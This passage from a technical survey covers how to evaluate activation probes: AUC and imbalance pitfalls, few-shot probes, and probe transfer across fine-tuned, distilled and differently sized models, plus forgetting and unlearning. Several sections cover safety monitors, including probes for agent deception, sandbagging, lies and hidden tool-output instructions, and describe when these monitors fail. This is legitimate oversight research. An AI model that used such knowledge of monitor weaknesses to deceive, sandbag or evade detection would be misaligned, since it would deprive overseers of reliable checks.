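AUC averages over all pairs of a positive and a negative example, so it can be high even if a few negatives score above most of the positives. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a more extreme example. The probe had to predict whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUC was 0.922, yet with a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of 38 positive cases. Some of the contrast arises because AUC compared single attempts, while each case contained ten attempts and counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the probe. With ten independent safe attempts and a 5% false-positive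 rate for each, about 40% of cases would have a false alarm.

AUC also doesn't measure whether the probe's probabilities are right. In the hospital data, the predicted probabilities were badly wrong for African American patients, yet AUC was higher for them than for white patients. AUC doesn't measure precision either, as *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out. In our first table, precision falls from 89% to 14% while AUC stays the same.

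Many researchers therefore recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for rare features. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024). They prove that swapping a negative example with the positive example ranked just below it raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. The choice between the two measures depends on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the feature is. The precision-recall area is also unsuitable for comparing networks whose labels have different proportions of positive examples, because random guessing scores 0.5 when half the examples are positive and 0.02 when one in fifty is.

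F1 does not count the negatives that the probe classifies correctly. A probe that labels every example positive gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set, which may look like a modest success, but 0.04 when one example in fifty is positive.

A balanced accuracy score doesn't show how few positives it may be based on. If 16 of 800 test texts are French, a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of 10 points, and balanced accuracy has a standard error of about 5. With 400 French texts out of 800, the standard error of balanced accuracy would be only 1.3 points. AUC has the same weakness. If the true AUC is 0.9, an estimate from five positives and 95 negatives has a standard error of roughly 0.08. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses AUC to compare probes on 113 datasets while varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%. AUC doesn't require choosing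 a threshold, but with 5% positives, a precise estimate still needs a large test set.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate describes only one point on the ROC curve. Its threshold is also hard to estimate, since it depends on the few highest-scoring negatives. Suppose we set the threshold at the highest score among m independent negatives. The true false-positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m scores fall below the top 5% of negative scores, which has a probability of 0.95^m. This probability falls below 5% at m = 59, so Gao requires at least 59 independent negatives. For a 1% false-positive rate, the same calculation gives 299.

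### Probes with few positive examples

Some features are so rare that researchers have only a handful of positive examples but thousands of negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negatives help. They trained some probes to detect spam emails, using Gemma 2 9B, and others to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B. For each number of positives, they compared a balanced training set with one that had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. The test sets were always half positive, so the balance of the test data couldn't affect the comparison.

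| Positives in training | AUC gain from extra negatives, spam | AUC gain from extra negatives, honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

These are averages over the five probes with the highest AUC for 1 to 10 positives. Adding artificial positives also helped a little. Doubling the number of positives with spam emails written by a language model raised AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real ones. With ten or twenty times as many, performance got worse, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the artificial emails.

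The Gaussian model can explain why extra negatives help most when positives are scarce. In a probe based on class averages, the error in each weight has variance 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, the variance is 0.4. Raising the negatives to 1,750 cuts it to about 0.2, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.2. For an easy feature (D = 4) at width 128, the extra negatives raise AUC from about 0.92 to 0.96. With 100 positives, going from 100 negatives to 1,750 raises AUC only from 0.996 to 0.997, because the weights were already accurate.

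King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, analyze 303,814 pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. They argue that researchers could discard nearly 300,000 of the peaceful pairs with little effect on the conclusions, as long as they correct for the changed class frequency.

With only a few positives, the probe can also learn the wrong direction. In *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, Glasserman and Li (2021) let the number of negatives grow without limit while the positives stay fixed. The intercept of a logistic regression then goes to minus infinity, but the weights converge to finite values. According to *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (2022), these limiting weights depend on the positives only through their average. If our only three French texts are all legal contracts, their average will point partly in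 the direction of "legal contract", and adding more negatives won't change it.

### Rare features in networks of different sizes

With few positive examples, wider networks may be harder to probe because the probe has more weights to estimate. In the Gaussian example with D = 4, five positives and 1,750 negatives, AUC falls from about 0.96 at width 128 to 0.78 at width 1,024.

Tyagi and Heimersheim found the opposite tendency when they repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on the larger models tended to need fewer positive examples to reach a given score. The effect was strongest with 1 to 10 positives. One explanation is that larger models separate spam from other email more strongly, or along fewer directions, and that this outweighs the extra noise from their width.

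The evidence for this trend is limited to one fairly easy task and one layer per model, and the trend was not perfectly monotonic. Tyagi and Heimersheim also kept only the emails that each model could classify correctly when prompted, so different models may have been tested on different emails.

If the trend holds more widely, testing a rare feature with few positives will tend to favour the teacher over a smaller student. Suppose the teacher's probe has an AUC of 0.95 with five positives and the student's has 0.85, but both reach 0.97 with 50. Someone with only five positives would see a large drop and might conclude that the student had lost the feature. The student still has the feature, but a probe needs more positives to learn it from the student than from the teacher.

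It is therefore better to vary the number of positives and compare how many each network needs to reach a chosen score. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes this kind of measure for training examples in general. It compares three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, a layer of a network trained on photographs, and the compressed code of a network trained on the digits.

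| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Compressed code | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

The compressed code had the lowest loss with 60 examples and the highest with 31,936. With 60 examples, Whitney and colleagues' proposed measure would give "more than 60" for all three representations instead of ranking them.

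## What if the data or the representation has shifted since the probe was trained?

Suppose a probe for French scores 99% when we train it and 70% a month later. The new test texts might be chat logs, while the old ones were newspaper articles. Nobody has changed the network in that case, so it can't have lost anything. Or the texts might be the same, but someone has fine-tuned the network so that it gives them different representations. The network may then have lost the feature, but a frozen probe can also fail just because the representation has moved. (A change in the share of French texts can lower accuracy too, because it moves the best threshold.)

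### Cues that accompany the feature in training

A classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to tell grass from sand. It will then do well on similar photographs but label a cow on a beach as a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) use this example in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* to explain what happened to probes for truth.

They trained probes with three hidden layers to separate true statements from false ones, using the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained each probe on statements about several topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a topic left out of its training data. They then negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

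| Test statements | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after some training on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so most of the scores in the middle column are worse than guessing. For the last column, the probes were also trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic. For the test on facts, the training data had 550 negated statements among more than 16,000 others, so a probe could still do well in training with a cue that fails on negations.

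Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting a property that merely correlates with truth in simple statements. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". Careful selection of training data can rule out some of these, but not all, because we can only train on statements whose truth we already know.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a likely explanation in several later models, including LLaMA 3 8B. They describe the activation for a statement as

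a ≈ μ + t·g + t·s·q

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g points from false to true for all statements. Moving along the direction q leads from false statements to true ones if they are affirmative, but the other way round if they contain a negation, so q tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not".

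If all the training statements are affirmative, s is always 1 and the two directions can't be told apart. A probe based on class averages then uses g + q as its weights. On a negated statement, its score is

t(g − q)·(g + q) = t(|g|² − |q|²)

If q is longer than g, the probe's score has the wrong sign for every negated statement. For example, if g has length 1, q has length 1.2 and they are at right angles, a true affirmative statement scores 2.44 and a true negated one scores −0.44. Noise would raise the accuracy on negated statements from 0% towards 50%, which is consistent with the accuracy of about 40% on facts.

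When Bürger and colleagues fitted g and q on both affirmative and negated statements, g alone classified both kinds accurately, even on new topics. So these models did represent truth in a form that a linear probe could read. LLaMA 30B probably did too, although Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were nonlinear and nobody has fitted g and q to their data.

Truth probes are still fragile. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who believe false things, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A probe that had only learned to detect the character would fail this way.

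### Deception probes limited to a few components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, directly tested whether the signal remained when a probe failed on new data. They trained linear probes on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B to detect deceptive answers in role-playing scenarios, then tested the probes on reports about insider trading, questions asking the model to confirm the insider trading, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

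The ordinary probe, trained on role-play data, had an AUC of 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on those two datasets reached 0.936 and 0.869, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. Those components therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe's weights didn't carry over to the other datasets.

Yoo and Skapars then looked for a subset of the 100 components on which a role-play probe would work:

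1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component in turn. Each time, fit a probe to the role-play labels and measure its AUC on labelled examples from the target dataset.
3. Keep the component that raises AUC the most.
4. Repeat until no component raises AUC by more than 0.001.

The search stopped after an average of 15 components for the reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The AUCs below come from target examples that the search did not use.

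| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Removing components can help by removing cues. If one component separates cows from camels and another separates grass from sand, a probe without the second has to use the animals. The result is also better evidence of a shared feature than the target-trained probe is, because the selected components have to work with weights fitted to role-play. A probe trained on sandbagging data might instead use a cue found only in that dataset.

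However, the search needs labels from the target data, so someone with only the role-play data could not have run it. Simpler rules for choosing components did worse. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full representation, and those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target data did worse than chance on sandbagging.

To avoid using target labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values of each component and asked it to rate how well the contrast would generalise. The 19 highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-guided probe on the reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tested one model and one training dataset.

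Cues can also produce a false difference between a teacher and a student tested on the same new texts. The teacher's probe might use the feature itself while the student's uses a cue, perhaps because the cue has more variance in the student. Only the student's probe would fail on the new texts. Refitting both probes on labelled examples from the new texts would show whether the student still has the feature.

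### How a frozen probe fails on a changed network

Now suppose the texts stay the same but the network changes. Take the two Gaussian clouds from the earlier example with D = 2. Along the probe's weights, their centres are at 6 and 4, so the best threshold is 5. None of the changes in this table makes the classes harder to separate, and a refitted probe would score 84.1% after each one.

| Change to the representation | Frozen probe's accuracy | Frozen probe's AUC |
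|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 0.92 |
| Rotate by 30° about the midpoint of the centres | 80.7% | 0.89 |
| Rotate by 90° about the midpoint | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| Move every point by 3 along the probe's weights | 51.1% | 0.92 |
| Halve every coordinate | 50.0% | 0.92 |

Rotating by an angle θ multiplies the distance between the centres, measured along the probe's weights, by cos θ. Moving or shrinking the clouds puts nearly all the texts on one side of the threshold but keeps them in the same order, so AUC doesn't change.

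Rescaling the coordinates by different amounts can lower AUC as well. Suppose the first coordinate, h₁, is f + n and the second, h₂, is n, where f is 1 for French texts and −1 for others, and n is noise with a standard deviation of 4. The probe h₁ − h₂ cancels the noise and is always right. If h₂ shrinks by half, the same probe gives f + n/2 and its AUC falls from 1 to 0.76. A refitted probe would use h₁ − 2h₂ and always be right.

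### Four base models and their successors

A rotation of 30° should therefore do little harm, and Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found this in practice. He trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests. For each base model, he then applied the unchanged probes to the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and to a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1. Unlike Sarkar and Deka's students, these distilled models start from the base model's weights and keep its width, so a frozen probe fits them without conversion.

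Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one kind of safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. He tested each probe only on kinds of prompt that were absent from its training data. He measured rotation as the angle between the two models' safety directions, each running from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

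| Base model | Frozen probe on base | Successor | Rotation | Frozen probe on successor | Refitted probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
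| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On about 2,000 prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

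If rotation were the only problem and the classes were round Gaussian clouds, the frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the class separation available in the successor. For the distilled models, that fraction would be 82–86%, but the probes kept 88–98%. Some of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts, so the rotation isn't specific to harmfulness.

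The refitted probes had a higher AUC than the frozen ones on all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033. A frozen probe's score can therefore stay stable even when the representation has improved. The XSTest results are also too imprecise to rule out a loss. For one distilled model, the 95% interval included a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that these intervals are too narrow because the test rounds shared most of their training data.

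### Text-only baselines

A frozen probe might stay accurate when the network changes because both networks preserve the words of the prompt. To measure how accurate a classifier can be using only the text, Tsatsos trained one on sequences of three to five characters, without using any network. The classifier and the probes were both trained on XSTest.

| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench |
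|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

The probes clearly beat the text classifier on XSTest. On OR-Bench, their lead shrank to 0.03 for Llama. Changing the prompts lowered the probes' scores by 0.09 to 0.24, while changing the network had lowered them by at most 0.015. Someone who tested the base model on XSTest and its successor on OR-Bench would see a large drop and might wrongly attribute it to the successor.

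OR-Bench's safe prompts are meant to sound harmful, and the probes flagged 29–42% of them. The probes separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, with an AUC of at least 0.944. The probes seem to detect partly whether a request sounds harmful and partly whether it is harmful.

Their thresholds did not transfer either. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, because those prompts scored lower overall.

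Like Braun's surface classifier, a text-only classifier can't explain a difference between two networks. But if it scored as well as the probe, a stable probe score would be poor evidence that a successor network had kept anything more than information about the words.

### Probes that failed within 1,500 steps

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that frozen probes were much more fragile in small transformers of width 256, trained from scratch on stories built from templates. The probes were trained to read facts such as the place or the object in a story. After the networks had trained for 1,500 more steps, the frozen probes were close to chance in all three. Probes were also at chance in all six cases where Dingeto moved one to a network trained from a different random start.

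Yet the new network still contained the facts. Dingeto ran the same stories through the old and the new network, which gave about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) between them. Fitting the map required no labels, and it restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. A pure rotation restored only about half of the lost performance, so the change between the networks also involved stretching the space.

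Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reports results between these extremes. Duan trained four kinds of safety probe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them to updated versions of the same models. Quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, lowered the median AUC by at most 0.006. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.037 to 0.057, depending on the method, and 43–54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC.

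Most of this loss was also reversible. Duan refitted probes in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. An alignment map fitted without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard for repair was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUC or rise above 0.70, but the results were often much better. For example, probes for private information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to about 0.855, their level on the original models. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two networks.

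### Why the results differ

One difference is how much the networks changed. Tsatsos used large pretrained models and successors built on them, while Dingeto's networks were small and newly trained. Some were trained for only 3,000 steps, so another 1,500 could reorganise them considerably. Tsatsos also checked some successors trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', and the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

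How well a probe holds up also depends on the feature. Across all of Duan's updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes for whether a model should refuse a request. The refusal probes used XSTest prompts, as Tsatsos did, so Tsatsos may have picked an unusually stable feature. Duan suggests that private details, such as a phone number in an otherwise similar text, may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning moves more easily. Dingeto's facts are similarly specific. However, two of Duan's seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to handle private information differently, which may also have made the privacy probes fail more often.

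The measures differ too. Dingeto measured whether probes predicted the right place or object, and a general shift in the activations can make those predictions wrong. Tsatsos measured AUC, which such a shift doesn't affect. The difference in measures can explain only part of the gap, because Duan also measured AUC and found larger losses.

None of the three varied these factors one at a time. A clearer test would track a broad feature and a specific one as a single network trains, and score both the same way.

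### Comparing frozen, realigned and refitted probes

A realigned probe is an old probe applied to the new network's activations after a map has converted them to the old network's coordinates. If h′ is the new representation and the map is Ah′ + c, the old probe gives the score

w·(Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the new coordinates plus an offset, so a realigned probe is a linear probe on the new network. It can't be more accurate than the best possible refitted probe. If the realigned probe is accurate, the feature is linearly decodable in the new network.

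| Frozen | Realigned | Refitted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The representation moved, and the map undoes the move |
| Low | Low | High | The feature is linearly decodable, but the map missed it |
| Low | High | Low | The refitted probe had too few labels or poor settings |
| Low | Low | Low | The feature may be gone, in a nonlinear form, or too hard to learn from the data |

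The last row describes what Dingeto calls collapse. When Dingeto trained networks to bring their activations closer to a reconstruction of those activations, refitted probes lost accuracy too, although the networks predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concludes that the information itself was gone. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that linear probes could no longer read it. (Further training can also cause a network to forget a feature, and refitted probes would then fail as well.)

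A successful realignment doesn't show that the new network computes the feature in the same way as the old one. If we fit the map by ordinary least squares, the realigned probe is identical to a linear regression trained on the new representation to predict the old probe's scores, which take the place of human labels. A regression on an untrained network's representation might also predict those scores well if the representation preserves the words. For comparison, it would be worth fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network and to simple features of the text.

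### Maps between different widths

Moving a probe from teacher to student requires a map, because their widths differ. A linear map from the student's 128 coordinates to the teacher's 1,024 has 131,072 weights, but for a single probe fitted by least squares, only 129 combined numbers matter. A map from teacher to student has 1,025 such numbers, so with 600 unlabelled texts, a regression on the teacher's coordinates could usually match any set of scores perfectly, even random ones.

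Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six language models with widths from 2,560 to 4,096 by mapping one model's representation space to another's. They fitted each map to 600 unlabelled sentences and allowed it to rotate the space but not stretch it. On tasks where the label depends only on the prompt, such as recognising unsafe requests, transferred probes based on class averages achieved 94–99.5% of the improvement over a chance AUC of 0.5 that the same kind of probe achieved when trained on the target model.

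More flexible maps matched the two networks' activations on the 600 sentences more closely but transferred the probes worse, even when Alpman and Altun fitted them to up to 20,000 sentences. These maps shrink some directions much more than others, which can turn a probe's weights away from the feature. A map that closely matches two networks' activations may therefore still transfer a probe poorly.

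This seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that rotation recovers only half of the loss, but the two studies fitted and tested their maps differently. Dingeto used the same kind of simple story for both, with about 27 pairs of activations per coordinate. Alpman and Altun fitted theirs to encyclopedia-style text, at first with fewer sentences than coordinates, and tested them on very different prompts. A flexible map is more likely to outperform a rotation in Dingeto's setting than in Alpman and Altun's, where it can more easily overfit.

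The kind of probe also affected the results. On XSTest, moved probes based on class averages had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression. Alpman and Altun think this is because logistic regression relies more on directions with little variance, which don't transfer well.

Probes moved from one model to another did much worse at predicting sycophancy, which here means that a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Logistic probes trained on the target model had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for those moved from another model. This is partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts, so the correct labels differed between them. In such cases, a probe can fail on a second network even if the map between the two networks is perfect.

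If the map might be inaccurate, it is safer to refit the probe on labelled texts. Sarkar and Deka refitted the probe for every student, so neither an outdated probe nor an inaccurate map can explain the half-point drop for French.

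## When does a fall in probe accuracy show real loss?

Researchers who study forgetting probe the same network before and after further training, so the width, the labels and the test examples stay the same. They can therefore rule out several of these explanations, and a drop in a refitted probe's accuracy is better evidence of loss than it would be in a comparison between two different networks. Researchers still disagree about how much networks forget.

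### The outputs fall further than the probe

In continual learning, a network trains on one task after another. The tasks often share a representation, and each has its own head, a final layer that turns the representation into class scores. After training on later tasks, the network often does very badly on earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, point out that later training may damage a network's representation less than its outputs on the old task suggest. The old task's output head is in effect a frozen probe, so it would fail completely even if later training only reordered the representation's coordinates. Davari and colleagues therefore refitted a linear probe on the old task's training data and measured how far its accuracy had fallen.

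Davari and colleagues trained an image network on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then on the other five. The network's accuracy on the first five fell from 85% to 63.6%. The accuracy of a refitted probe on the last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, and that of probes on earlier blocks changed by less than 1.3 points. In a longer experiment with ten tasks, the network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe refitted at the end still scored 64.8%. They concluded that the representations had lost little and kept the critical information.

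The probe scored 70.5% on a network four times as wide, so they also concluded that wider networks forget less. This conclusion is less certain, because width alone can raise a probe's accuracy.

### Dividing the loss by the gain

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, reply that a probe has less to lose than a head. Before the network trains on a task, that task's head can only guess. A probe does much better than guessing even then, because it learns from labelled examples and the network already has some useful visual features. Hess and colleagues therefore divide the loss by what training on the task had added:

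relative forgetting = (a_after − a_later) / (a_after − a_before)

Here a_before and a_after are the accuracies just before and just after the network trains on the task, and a_later is the accuracy after it has trained on other tasks. Suppose a probe scores 76% before, 80% after and 77% later. It has lost 3 of the 4 points it gained from training, so relative forgetting is 75%. With five classes, the head might score 20% before, 80% after and 35% later. It has lost 45 of the 60 points it gained, which is also 75%.

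Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 tasks, each with five classes from the photograph dataset MiniImageNet. After one further task, relative forgetting was as high for the probe as for the network's outputs. With more tasks, the probe's forgetting levelled off for tasks learned early, while the outputs kept getting worse. For tasks learned late, forgetting was at least as high for the probe as for the outputs.

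The two groups' results are compatible. The absolute drop shows how useful the representation still is for the old task, while relative forgetting measures how much of the improvement from learning that task has survived. Relative forgetting is more relevant to whether a network has lost something it learned. For example, the 5.7-point drop on CIFAR-10 would be 22% of the gain if a probe had scored 60% before the network learned the first task, but 73% if it had scored 78%.

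Relative forgetting is very sensitive to noise when the gain is small. In the example with 76%, 80% and 77%, an error of one point in each score could put the result anywhere between 25% and 150%. Hess and colleagues got a very noisy forgetting curve for a network trained without labels, because its probe accuracy rose only slightly during each task.

### Networks that never learned the task

Later tasks can also improve the representation for an earlier one, which hides some of the forgetting. To separate the two effects, Hess and colleagues trained another network on the same sequence but left one task out. This network can't forget the missing task, but it still benefits from the others. They also trained a network on the last task alone, for as many steps as the full sequence, and another on all the tasks at once. These are the probe accuracies at the end of training, averaged over five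 random sequences:

| Task probed | Trained on it, then on others | Never trained on it | Trained only on the last task | Trained on all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 72.7 | 87.3 |
| 6 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 74.8 | 89.0 |
| 11 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 88.6 |
| 16 | 78.4 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 89.4 |

On task 6, the final probe accuracy of a network that had trained on the task was only 1.4 points higher than that of a network that never had, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.3 for the two scores. Probes fitted immediately after training on a task averaged 86.0% across all tasks. If task 6 was typical, the network's accuracy had fallen about eight points from its peak, and the network had lost almost all of what it had gained from training on that task. The last column shows that a network of the same size can represent all the tasks well, so limited capacity doesn't explain the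 loss.

Hess and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten features would have helped with a new task. They saved a copy of the network after every task, joined the copies' representations into one long vector, and probed it on a twentieth task that no copy had trained on. This probe scored 82.0%, compared with 70.4% for a probe on the ordinary network. The long vector has up to 19 times as many coordinates, which could explain the difference, so they used principal components to reduce it to the original width. Accuracy fell slightly but was still clearly higher than the ordinary network's. Their main results also held when they replaced the linear probe with a classifier that compares each image with its nearest neighbours.

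A network that never saw the data is just as useful for judging machine unlearning, a set of methods for making a trained network forget chosen data without retraining it from scratch. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) applied seven unlearning methods to make CIFAR-10 networks forget airplanes. They fitted a linear probe for all ten classes to each network, and to one retrained without airplanes. The table shows five of the methods, all of which reduced the network's own accuracy on airplanes to zero.

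| Network | Probe accuracy, airplanes | Probe accuracy, other classes | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98% | |
| Retrained without airplanes | 45.1% | 98% | |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 98% | 98% |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 24% | 83% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 97% | 53% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 97% | 44% |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 98% | 28% |

We calculated the last column with the formula for relative forgetting, using the retrained network's score as a_before. After SCRUB, probe accuracy was 46%, about the same as on the retrained network, which never trained on airplanes. So although 46% is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, it doesn't show that SCRUB left a lot of information about airplanes. After POUR-P, probe accuracy was 38 points higher than on the retrained network, so the POUR-P network had kept much of what it learned about airplanes.

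UNSIR also removed most of the gain, but it severely damaged the representation of everything else. Showing that a network has lost one particular feature therefore requires evidence that it kept other features.

The baseline of 45.1% depends on how the networks and the probe were trained. All these networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, which probably gave even the retrained network some features that help to recognise airplanes. The probe had only ten passes through the data at a low learning rate, so a better-fitted probe might have scored higher. The original network had also trained on the airplane images used in the test, so part of its 98.2% may come from having fitted those images.

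Relearning speed is another common test, but its results don't always match the probe's. Yong and colleagues retrained the networks on five airplane images and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on airplanes. SSD's network took 25 to 35 passes, while seven of the ten networks retrained from scratch took 44 to 48 and the other three never reached 90%. Amnesiac's network also never reached 90%, although its probe accuracy was higher than SSD's. SCRUB's network took only four or five passes, but its accuracy on all other classes fell to zero, so it had probably just learned to label every image an airplane.

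### Features that a linear map brings back

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, followed individual features instead of whole tasks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on an image network's representations after the network had learned a task, and treated the autoencoder's units as approximate features. After the network had learned another task, they put the old task's images through it again and checked each unit that used to be active:

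1. If the unit was still active, they called it retained.
2. If not, they used a linear map to convert the new representations back to the old coordinates. If the unit became active again, they called it recovered.
3. If it didn't, they trained a linear probe on the new representations to predict on which images the unit had been active. If the probe's F1 score was above zero, they called the unit decodable.
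4. If F1 was exactly zero, they called the unit lost.

Many units seemed to disappear after the second task, but the map recovered a large share of them. It worked best for networks trained with Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes in the network's outputs for earlier tasks. In one experiment with this method, almost no units were still missing after mapping. The map also restored most of the accuracy of classifiers fitted before the second task, but the recovery was incomplete with the other three training methods. A nonlinear map did no better.

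Filus and colleagues found no lost units, but this result means very little because they counted a unit as decodable if the probe's F1 was above zero, which requires only one correctly identified positive example. If a unit is active on 5% of images, guessing "active" by coin toss gives an F1 of about 0.09, so a unit about which the network had kept no information would almost certainly count as decodable. They acknowledge that a very low F1 may mean only marginal recovery, and they also report balanced accuracy, which varied widely between units. A better test would require balanced accuracy to be reliably above 50% and above what the same probe achieves on a network that never trained on the task.

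### Behaviour changes long before the representation

A network can stop doing something while its representation stays nearly the same. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into any of several pairs of symbols. Four rounds of expansion produce a text of 16 tokens. They trained transformers on the full grammar, then deleted half of the expansion rules and continued training on texts that used only the remaining rules.

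The share of expansions in the model's own texts that used deleted rules soon fell from about half to nearly zero. To test whether the model could still parse text that used deleted rules, Luo and colleagues took a text, replaced one expansion with a deleted alternative for the same symbol, and compared the model's representations of the two versions. The representations stayed almost identical until training had gone on for orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model could also predict the continuation of a text whose earlier part used deleted rules.

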